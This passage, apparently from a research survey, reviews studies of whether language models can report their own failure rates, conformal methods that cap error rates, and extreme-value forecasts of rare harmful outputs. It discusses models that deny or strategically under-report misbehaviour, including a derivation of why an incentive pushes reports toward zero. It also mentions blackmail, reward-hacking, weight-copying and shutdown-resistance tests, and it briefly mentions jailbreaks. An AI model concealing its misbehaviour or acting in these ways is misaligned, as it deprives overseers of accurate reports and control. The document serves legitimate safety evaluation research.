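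Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) were more successful in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They used reinforcement learning on many kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, including how often some feature would appear in its output. Before any such training, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for one task would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. If 92% were correct, the chance of seeing those functions in at most one of five samples would be about 1 in 5,000.

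Training improved the average score for three model families. Zeng and colleagues usually took the correct answers from the model before training, and updating those answers during training made no significant difference. This result is compatible with the shift in Llama's behaviour, because the two studies trained models in different ways on different behaviours, but it shows that a shift isn't always large enough to matter. The improvement may not reflect self-knowledge, since a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did.

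### Evidence that self-reports carry information

Models can sometimes report a large change in their own behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured the models' harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves without showing them examples of their behaviour.

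On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia had an average harmfulness of 0.71 and rated themselves 0.62. After retraining, their harmfulness fell to 0.43 and their self-rating to 0.14. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. General knowledge of AI assistants can't easily explain this correlation, because the self-ratings changed with each model's training. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful without any introspection, but a developer could still use such a report as a warning.

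The harmfulness score would be a poor estimate of a failure rate because it counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. If every response had a 10% chance of being harmful, the worst of ten would be harmful 65% of the time. So the gap between 0.43 and 0.14 after retraining doesn't show that the models understated how often they cause harm.

Models' answers to specific questions can also predict their behaviour later in the same conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards particular behaviours, such as giving in to social pressure, and then tested those behaviours. For sycophancy, the correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.47 within one conversation and −0.07 when the questions and the test were in separate conversations. For honesty about confidence, the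 drop was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.53.

The models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly stable between the two arrangements, but their behaviour was not. This suggests that answering the questions changed what the models did next. If so, the correlation of 0.47 applies only to conversations that begin with a questionnaire, and few users begin that way.

Refusals are easier to predict. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, in three wordings each. The models predicted whether they would refuse and then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Depending on the model, 80% to 96% of predictions were right. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy was 56% to 79%. Gondil did not ask models to predict one another's refusals, so the high accuracy may come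 from models recognising requests that almost any model would refuse.

When a model's refusal rate is estimated from its own predictions, opposite errors can cancel out, as in Yang and colleagues' test of delegation. In 900 trials, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted 60 refusals and missed 3, so it overestimated its refusal rate by about 6 percentage points. GPT-5.2 made more mistakes, wrongly predicting 45 refusals and missing 55, but it underestimated its rate by only about 1 point.

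### Questionnaires that don't predict behaviour

Researchers have often given models personality questionnaires designed for people. Kocielnik and colleagues found that scores on the Big Five, the most common personality framework, predicted almost nothing about a model's behavior, even within one conversation. This could simply mean that human personality traits describe language models badly.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared what models reported about their own behavior with how 151 people rated samples of their writing. Each model answered 300 items 30 times. The items were written for the study and covered things that language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09.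 The correlation was 0.40 for wordiness, with wide uncertainty, and −0.14 for caution, even though caution was the trait that people rated most reliably.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness. In situations where people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. But a self-rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't predict how often a model will recommend the impulsive action, so the study shows a mismatch without measuring its size.

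Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the gap between what models say they would do and what they do should be even wider for agents. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that a new version will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would find a cheerful email about an update among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out the opportunity to copy itself. A sincere answer might therefore not predict what the agent does.

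Blandfort and Pawar checked a related explanation for their results, that the models might have been answering correctly about situations different from those in the tests. They generated new scenarios from the same brief descriptions and measured the models' behaviour in them. The models' answers mostly did not match this behaviour any better than they had matched behaviour in the original tests.

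### Why the studies disagree

The correlations in these studies compare different things.

| Study | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vaugrante and colleagues | 15 versions of GPT-4.1, from harmless to very harmful | 0.79 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, same conversation | One model under different settings and prompts, for sycophancy | 0.47 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, separate conversations | The same | −0.07 |
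| Contreras | 25 ordinary models | 0.09 |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Conditions within a test, for one model | 0.04 |

A model that has become much more harmful can produce the highest correlation in the table just by reporting that change. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, it would also need to know which situations bring out the harm. Ordinary commercial models are harder to rank because they differ far less from one another than the harmful and harmless versions of GPT-4.1 do. The results are compatible if models can notice a drastic change in themselves but can't estimate how often they would misbehave in particular situations. A developer might then ask a model about itself after each round of training and investigate any sudden change in its answers, without treating those answers as rates of misbehavior.

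### Ignorance, denial and deception

A model that misbehaves 20% of the time may report 0% because it has no access to the rate, because training gave it a habit of denying misbehaviour, or because it has access to the rate but conceals it.

The best evidence that models lack access to their own rates of misbehavior is that their estimates fit other models' behavior almost as well as their own, even when they could see the exact items. A habit of giving low answers wouldn't explain this by itself, because low estimates could still differ between conditions. But where every answer is zero, this habit could hide whatever the models know about their own rates.

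In the test of forbidden tools, every model reported a 0% chance of misbehaving throughout. Blandfort and Pawar then asked which of two situations was more likely to lead the model to misbehave, a question it could answer without admitting to a rate. The correlation between the answers and actual behavior rose from zero to 0.21. It was 0.26 when they asked about AI agents in general, so the models had some knowledge that their 0% answers didn't reflect, but it probably wasn't specific to themselves.

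Other results also suggest that models tend to deny that they would misbehave. When the researchers described the reward-hacking test in detail, explaining that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points, a Gemini model's average estimate of how often it would do so fell from 75% to zero. If the model simply didn't know how it would behave, the added detail should not have had this effect.

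Deliberate misreporting is the hardest to test for. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model says only how many items on a list it would do. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of the rate without a direct admission. These estimates did not correlate with behaviour. This counts against the explanation that the model is merely reluctant to admit the behaviour directly, but a model deliberately hiding its rate could also adjust its count. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that a model that doesn't know its rate and one that lies consistently can produce identical transcripts.

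Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem, because they reward honesty only if the reporter cares about nothing but the score. Suppose a model believes its failure rate is q and reports r, and developers are more likely to withdraw models that report high rates. If this costs the model k × r, in the same units as the Brier score, the part of its expected loss that depends on r is

(r − q)² + k × r.

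If q is the failure rate a model believes it has and k is the strength of its incentive to report a low one, the model does best by reporting r = q − k/2, or zero if that is negative. With k = 0.02, a model that believes its rate is 20% does best by reporting 19%, and one that believes its rate is 1% does best by reporting zero. Even a small incentive can therefore lead a model to report that a rare failure never happens. Training that slightly favours reassuring answers would have the same effect on a model with no intention to deceive.

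Researchers could search a model's internal activations for the misbehavior rate it fails to report. Finding it would rule out ignorance, but wouldn't show whether the model was answering out of habit or lying. Changing the stakes might, since a lie should depend on the consequences of admitting misbehavior and a habitual answer should not. This test would work only if the model believed the consequences were real. The harmful versions of GPT-4.1 openly described themselves as harmful, but Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic deception might hide it.

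### An honest range

None of these studies asked a model for a range or a distribution over its rate. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a single whole percentage. Gondil asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, but about a single refusal, not a rate. Asking a model repeatedly wouldn't reveal its uncertainty either, as ChatGPT's trivia forecasts showed.

The correlations roughly indicate how wide an honest range should be. If a model's predictions have a correlation of r with the true rates, the errors of the best linear estimate based on them have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the true rates. A correlation of 0.24 leaves 97% of the original spread, and one of 0.53 leaves 85%. A model that relies only on its own predictions should therefore give a range almost as wide as the one it would give without them.

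A language model would estimate its own rate of misbehavior better by starting from the measured rates of similar models. Suppose those rates average 20% in some situation. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, estimates of this kind were wrong by 18 percentage points on average. A Beta(0.4, 1.6) distribution has a mean of 20% and about that average error, and it carries as much information as two test runs. Its 90% range is about 0.03% to 71%, with a 13% chance that the model misbehaves more than half the time.

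A report this vague is still useful because it shows the developer that even a few tests would be worth running, whereas a confident answer of 0% gives no reason to run them. Twenty independent runs without misbehaviour would lower the mean to 1.8% and the top of the range to about 7.5%.

For models that rarely misbehave, the range has to include much smaller rates. GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in 480 runs of the blackmail tests with reasoning off, or in 480 with it on. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound for each setting is about 0.6%, assuming that GPT-5.5 didn't behave better because it recognised the tests. An honest range would then lie mostly below 1%, and a format that allows only whole percentages is too coarse to distinguish one failure in 200 runs from one in a million.

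## Conformal guarantees on a language model's error rate

Conformal methods can limit a language model's error rate without relying on the model's own estimate of that rate. They use the model's confidence only to rank its answers, and they use held-out examples with known answers to set the confidence level below which the model abstains. If future questions resemble the held-out ones, the error rate on average stays below a limit the developer chooses, but some questions go unanswered.

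### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, and its developer wants it to answer at most a fraction α of questions wrongly. The standard procedure, split conformal prediction, has five steps.

1. The developer sets aside n questions with known answers that played no part in training. These form the calibration sample.
2. The developer gives each question a score that is high if the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option.
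3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new question, the system scores every option in the same way and discards those above the threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives the guarantee that the system discards the right option with probability more than α − 1/(n + 1) and at most α. The system can answer wrongly only if it has discarded the right option, so the probability of a wrong answer is also at most α.

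The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable and that no scores tie. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the chance that the new score is larger is exactly 1 in 100. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the system then abstains more often.

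### Conformal risk control

Many outputs are not choices from a list, and some failures are worse than others. Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss between 0 and a maximum B, provided that the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose a model answers only if its confidence is at least λ. The loss on a question is 1 if the model answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains, so B = 1. If R̂(λ) is the average loss over the calibration sample, the developer chooses the smallest λ for which

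n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new exchangeable question is then at most α. If m wrong answers pass the threshold, the condition becomes (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, which treats the new question as a failure. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 1%, at most nine wrong answers can pass the threshold.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses this formula to decide when a helpful model should hand over to a more cautious one, called the Guardian. If the first model scores one response well above the rest, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the leading responses. The loss measures how far the leading responses fall short of the best available one according to the Guardian's scores, so harms those scores miss don't count towards the limit. Calibration takes only a few hundred examples, but the term B/(n + 1) means 500 examples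 can't support a limit below about 1 in 500.

### Three different guarantees

Both procedures limit the average error rate across all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) says the guarantee applies to "a not-yet-calibrated conformal predictor". Once the developer draws one sample and fixes the threshold, the system has a particular error rate, called the realised error rate here, which may be above or below α.

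For independent questions with continuous scores, the realised error rate varies between calibration samples according to a Beta distribution, Beta(n + 1 − k, k). With a limit of 1%, a sample of 99 questions gives Beta(1, 99) and a sample of 9,999 gives Beta(100, 9900). These are the distributions of Models A and B from the first section. The conformal guarantee is 1% in both cases, but only the smaller sample leaves a serious chance that the realised error rate is above 2%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the average guarantee holds even for a very small calibration sample. A large sample is useful because it reduces the variance of the realised error rate, which is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

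A stronger guarantee is that the realised error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) provides this for systems that choose between two classes. The method uses the Beta distribution to find the least strict threshold for which the probability of the error rate exceeding α is at most δ.

Neither guarantee covers each kind of input separately. A system could meet a limit of 1% overall while failing on 5.5% of legal questions, as in the first section's example. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee an error rate of at most α for every possible input. The calibration sample contains no evidence about how the model behaves on most individual inputs. The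 paper instead lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt, such as its difficulty, which gives a guarantee for groups that those features can describe. It also offers a high-probability version, which lowers the target error rate by a safety margin. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so getting it below 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 100 million examples, ignoring constants.

Only one of the three guarantees, the high-probability one, resembles a statement of uncertainty about the failure rate. But δ describes the procedure, as it does for an upper confidence bound, and not what the model or its developer believes.

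The difference matters once the developer has seen the scores. Suppose the largest calibration score is 0.6, but an earlier version of the model often scored 0.9 on similar questions. The developer should suspect that the sample was unusually easy, which would make the threshold too low and the realised error rate too high. The guarantee does not account for that suspicion. Ramos and colleagues describe an argument from de Finetti's theorem that exchangeability alone produces the Beta distribution. Someone who judges the questions exchangeable should therefore believe that distribution before calibration, but may have reason to revise it after seeing the scores.

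### A limit of 1 in 10,000

To answer any question under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the multiple-choice system needs at least 9,999 calibration questions. With fewer, k is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and the system meets the limit by keeping every option and always abstaining.

With exactly 9,999 questions, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the realised error rate follows Beta(1, 9999). The chance that it exceeds x is (1 − x)^9999, which is about 37% when x is 1 in 10,000 and about 5% when x is 3 in 10,000. The second figure matches the rule of three. The table compares the average guarantee with the high-probability one, using δ = 5%.

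| Guarantee | Calibration questions | Threshold | Average error rate | Chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000 | Chance of exceeding 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9,999 | Largest score | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 5% |
| Average | 99,999 | Tenth largest | 1 in 10,000 | 46% | below 0.001% |
| High-probability | 29,999 | Largest score | 1 in 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% |
| High-probability | 99,999 | Fifth largest | 1 in 20,000 | 3% | below 0.000001% |

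Under the average guarantee, using ten times as many questions makes a large excess very unlikely but raises the chance of a small excess from 37% to 46%. As the sample grows, the distribution narrows around the limit and this chance approaches one half. A developer who wants the realised error rate to be below 1 in 10,000 needs the high-probability guarantee, which requires about three times the average guarantee's minimum number of questions.

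These figures assume that someone has marked every answer correctly. With 9,999 questions and a limit of 1 in 10,000, conformal risk control allows no apparent failures among the answers the model gives. If a marker wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000, the sample will contain about ten false failures, and the model will have to abstain at every confidence level up to the highest among them. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested the effect of marking errors at a much looser limit of 10%. When they flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, the share of questions that one model answered fell from 85% to 9%.

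### Errors among the answers given

A system that abstains has two error rates, one over all queries and one over the queries it answers. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, so the first rate is 2% and the second is 20%. The formulas above limit the first, but a user who has just received an answer probably cares more about the second.

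*Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) shows how far the average error rate across all dialogues can fall below the average among dialogues where the system makes a prediction. The system, a small neural network rather than a large language model, predicts whether a speaker's emotion is about to change. With error limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, its average error rates on one set of dialogues were 8%, 14% and 14%. But it made only 2% to 4% of the possible predictions, and a dialogue with no predictions counted as having no errors. Among dialogues with at least one prediction, the average error rate was between 51% and 57%.

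This is an extreme result from a test set with only 68 usable dialogues. On a larger set with a limit of 10%, the same kind of network had an error rate of 9% overall and 15% among dialogues with a prediction. The gap between these two rates could still be very large for a rare failure. If a system answers 1% of questions, a limit of 1 in 10,000 over all questions allows 1 in 100 of its answers to be wrong.

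One advantage of counting errors over all queries is that the errors from different parts of a system can be added together. Sun and colleagues use this to divide one error limit among three models that pass difficult queries along a chain. But the limit in their main comparison was 45%, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures.

Zwart points out that two systems with the same conformal guarantee can differ in how often they answer and how often their answers are wrong. Zwart suggests fixing the threshold and then measuring both rates on a fresh, labelled audit sample. The calibration sample is unsuitable because the developer used it to choose the threshold. The audit tests a fixed system, so the usual confidence bounds apply. For someone who has to report a failure rate, the audit is more informative than the conformal guarantee.

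### Which systems can meet a limit

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tried to directly limit the error rate among answers. The study covered 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a confidence score and an error limit between 5% and 20%. The six models had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were extracting names from text, extracting structured data, answering factual questions and answering exam questions. Kotte certified a configuration if some threshold kept an upper bound on the error rate among answers below the limit, with δ = 10%.

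Kotte could certify 51, 72 or 80 of the 716, depending on the bound. Over five random splits of the data, the method that certified the most exceeded its limit on the test data in only 1 of 409 cases.

Most of the others failed because the models made too many mistakes. Suppose a model would get a share μ of all questions wrong if it answered every one. It answers only a share p of them, and at most a share α of those answers are wrong. Even if it would have got every skipped question wrong, μ can't be more than αp + (1 − p), so the model must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of questions. On one dataset of factual questions, the average error rate was 80%, so a limit of 10% required abstaining on at least 78% of them.

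This minimum is small for a model that already performs well. A model that is wrong on 1% of questions could reduce its error rate to 1 in 10,000 by abstaining on just under 1% of them, but only if its confidence scores identified almost exactly the questions it would get wrong. The best general-purpose score in Kotte's study measured how often repeated answers agreed. It worked best on factual questions, but even there it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 82% of the time.

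The choice of bound also matters much more for rare failures. Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest possible variation between outcomes, while the empirical Bernstein bound uses the variation in the sample. The third method simulates bets that the error rate is below the limit and certifies the threshold if the stake grows tenfold. The last column applies Kotte's formulas to a sample in which every answer is right.

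| Method | Configurations certified | Answers needed to certify 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | about 150 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | about 70,000 |
| Betting | 80 | about 46,000 |

Hoeffding's bound is only moderately worse than the exact binomial bound at the limits Kotte tested, but it is impractical at a limit of 1 in 10,000. At that limit and the same δ, the exact binomial bound, which Salem and colleagues use, would need about 23,000 answers.

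### When the mix of inputs changes

The main objection to conformal guarantees is that the questions in deployment rarely resemble the calibration sample for long. Salem and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch with 1,172 school science questions and three small models. They set a 10% limit on the error rate among answers, with δ = 5%, and repeated each test 500 times. In the test with a changed mix of questions, the calibration sample had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the limit.

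| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, same mix | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| One threshold, more hard questions | 47% | 32% | 15% |
| Separate thresholds, more hard questions | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| One threshold, difficulty judged by another model | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Separate thresholds, difficulty judged by another model | 2% | 2% | 7% |

At first, Salem and colleagues sorted questions by the same confidence score that the threshold used, which could have made the failures look worse. The last two rows show that this doesn't fully explain the failures. Qwen's average error rate in the 47% case was 9.9%, so many of the violations were probably small.

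Even with an unchanged mix, failures were about twice as common as the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration sample of about 586 questions, but a valid bound should allow for sample size. One likelier cause is that they counted a violation whenever the error rate on a few hundred test questions was above 10%, which can happen by chance when the true rate is lower. They also tested 100 candidate thresholds and used the most permissive one that passed, which favours thresholds that passed by luck. Kotte avoids this by starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first that fails.

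Separate thresholds help because the error rate for any mix of groups is below the limit if each group's rate is. In the first section's example, a developer who had set separate limits for coding and legal work wouldn't need to know how much legal work to expect.

Guarantees for each group require more data and more abstention. Salem and colleagues' full method divides δ among the groups so that all the guarantees hold together, and it uses a broader group's threshold when a narrow one fails. With an unchanged mix, the method eliminated violations for Qwen and Llama but reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, ten groups that share a δ of 5% would each need about 53,000 answers without an error, or 530,000 in total.

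Separate thresholds also don't help if behaviour changes within a group or a new kind of input appears. If 1% of traffic comes from a new kind of task on which the model fails 5% of the time, an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 rises to 6 in 10,000. Changing the prompt can also raise the error rate. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate on the questions it answered rose to 20%, twice the limit. Recalibrating reduced it to 7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

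Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. An adaptive method that adjusts the threshold after each answer also failed in 14. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions, so they could have met the limit only by abstaining on at least a third of them. A stricter monitor, which lets the model answer only while the evidence indicates that its error rate is within the limit, had no violations. However, someone would have to keep marking the model's answers, including those withheld from users. Kotte proves that if the data can change arbitrarily, no method that uses only the outcomes of answered questions can guarantee the limit unless it never answers.

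### Warnings before any text

Conformal methods can also apply to predictions of what a model is about to do. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's behavior from its internal activations on the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes made a prediction only when they were confident enough.

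Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests were among the easiest behaviours to predict. The probe was confident on 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. It was harder to predict whether the model would break a required output format. On two of three datasets, the probe was confident about the JSON format for at least 8% of prompts, and at least 84% of those predictions were right. On the third, it made no confident predictions. Similar probes can also help detect jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on such probes reduced successful jailbreaks by 91%.

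The probes could not predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions much better than chance. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can use only information the model already has, and a model that lacks the right answer may not represent that its answer is wrong.

The conformal guarantee for these probes is weaker than the paper suggests. Ashok and May chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on held-out examples were right. This method doesn't account for sample size, and it concerns accuracy among confident predictions, which the standard theorem doesn't cover. The 84% result for the JSON format shows that the probes can miss the 90% target.

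A warning can also come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes that read a model's activations while it writes and warn when the model seems likely to get stuck in a loop. On Apertus and Llama models, the probes gave a warning before more than half of the loops. On a Mistral model, they detected 99% of the failures but found no clear signal before the loop began.

When failures are rare, a guarantee that limits the share of failures a probe misses is more useful than one on its overall accuracy. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a probe that always predicts good behaviour is right 99.99% of the time. Limiting missed failures requires calibrating the probe on failures alone, much as Zwart sets a separate threshold for each class. By the same rank argument as before, a limit of 10% on missed failures requires at least 9 recorded failures, and a limit of 1%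 requires at least 99. At one failure in 10,000 runs, collecting 99 would take about a million runs. Testers could collect failures sooner by provoking them, but those might not be exchangeable with the failures that occur in ordinary use.

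## Extrapolating rare failures from a small test

Even when a test produces no failures, evaluators can estimate how likely each prompt was to cause one. A prompt that got a safe answer might produce a harmful one once in 50,000 attempts, or once in 50. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these small probabilities and used them to forecast failures in simulated deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

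### The same query asked many times

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from the probability that a given query produces a failure, which they call the elicitation probability. One answer per query reveals little about this probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

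If a few unusual queries account for most of the risk, a small test will probably miss them and underestimate the failure rate. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the largest failure probabilities. They define Q(n) as the failure probability that one query in n exceeds, so Q(1,000) is roughly the largest to expect among 1,000 queries. They aim to estimate Q(100,000), for example, from a test of 1,000 queries.

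### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method first turns each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many independent draws much as the central limit theorem describes their average. For a wide class of distributions, the largest draw, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three standard forms. One is the Gumbel distribution, under which the chance of exceeding a value x is

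1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β).

Here μ and β set the location and the spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and this chance is close to ε itself, so its logarithm is a straight line in x. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. One query in n exceeds Q(n), so setting S = 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

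Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. They justify the Gumbel form partly by analogy with the training of language models, where log loss falls roughly in a straight line against log computing power. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the line continues.

Suppose the fitted line for a test of 1,000 queries gives Q(100) = 1 in a million and Q(1,000) = 1 in 10,000. Then a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5. The arithmetic is easier if the two probabilities are written as powers of ten, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, because the line implies that every tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by the same factor, here 1.5.

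| Queries | Exponent | Forecast of the largest per-query probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | about 6.5% |

None of these is the failure rate, which would be about 1.3 in a million if the line described every query. More than 90% of that rate would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000. A test that took one answer from each of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.13% chance of finding a failure. A deployment of 100,000 queries would have about a 12% chance of at least one failure.

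### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast failures in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments, "failure" meant that the model wrote one fixed harmful sentence, because the probability of a given sentence can be calculated exactly, without sampling.

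Forecasts of the largest per-query probability were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. In the worked example, an error of that size would turn 1.7% into 0.03% or 83%. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

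The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Their average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the share of queries whose probability of failure exceeds a threshold such as 50%, and 1.3 orders of magnitude for the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment.

A more realistic experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of the harmful information. This required 100 to 500 samples for each of 10,000 queries. The average error in forecasting the largest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the largest probability in the test as the forecast would have given an error of 0.47 orders. The probabilities were much larger in this experiment, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

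Jones and colleagues also tested choices to seek power, resist being shut down or copy the model's weights elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which set up an assistant for a job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions under each. On questions where no prompt in the test made the bad answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent at work, a point Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make about questionnaires.

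Jones and colleagues give no error bars for their forecasts and leave uncertainty estimates to later work. An interval based on the scatter of the ten highest scores would cover sampling noise. It wouldn't cover a tail that changes shape beyond the highest test score, a kind of query missing from the test, or a harmful answer worded differently from the fixed sentence.

### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

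*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates three sources of error in the forecast: noise in the test scores, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of input missing from the test.

The noise biases the forecast even if the tail is perfectly straight. To fit the line, the forecaster has to guess how rare each of the ten highest scores is. The usual guess for the highest of m scores is 1 in m + 1, which is correct for the average share of queries above it. But the line uses the logarithm of that share, and on a logarithmic scale the highest score is typically about 1.8 times rarer than the guess. The guesses for the lower scores are off by less, so the fitted line rises too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the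 actual one. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias exactly for a straight tail.

They can't remove the scatter. For ten scores and a 20-fold extrapolation, their formulas give an error whose standard deviation is equivalent to changing the deployment size by a factor of about 20. In the worked example, the forecast for 20,000 queries is 0.4%, and the range within one standard deviation is roughly 0.01% to 4%. An accurate error bar would be this wide from sampling noise alone.

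Curvature beyond the test makes the forecast too high if scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster.

The forecast is too low when the test lacks an especially dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of that kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 almost certainly contains some. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and they may fit a line well despite the omission.

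Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, they forecast from 250 messages to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the result was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They picked that example to show a large error, but eight of the other 39 sets of messages had larger underestimates.

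Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were too high more often than not. They probably differ from the WildChat result because one model wrote all the requests on a given subject from the same instructions, whereas people's own messages are much more varied. The WildChat result is the more relevant warning for developers.

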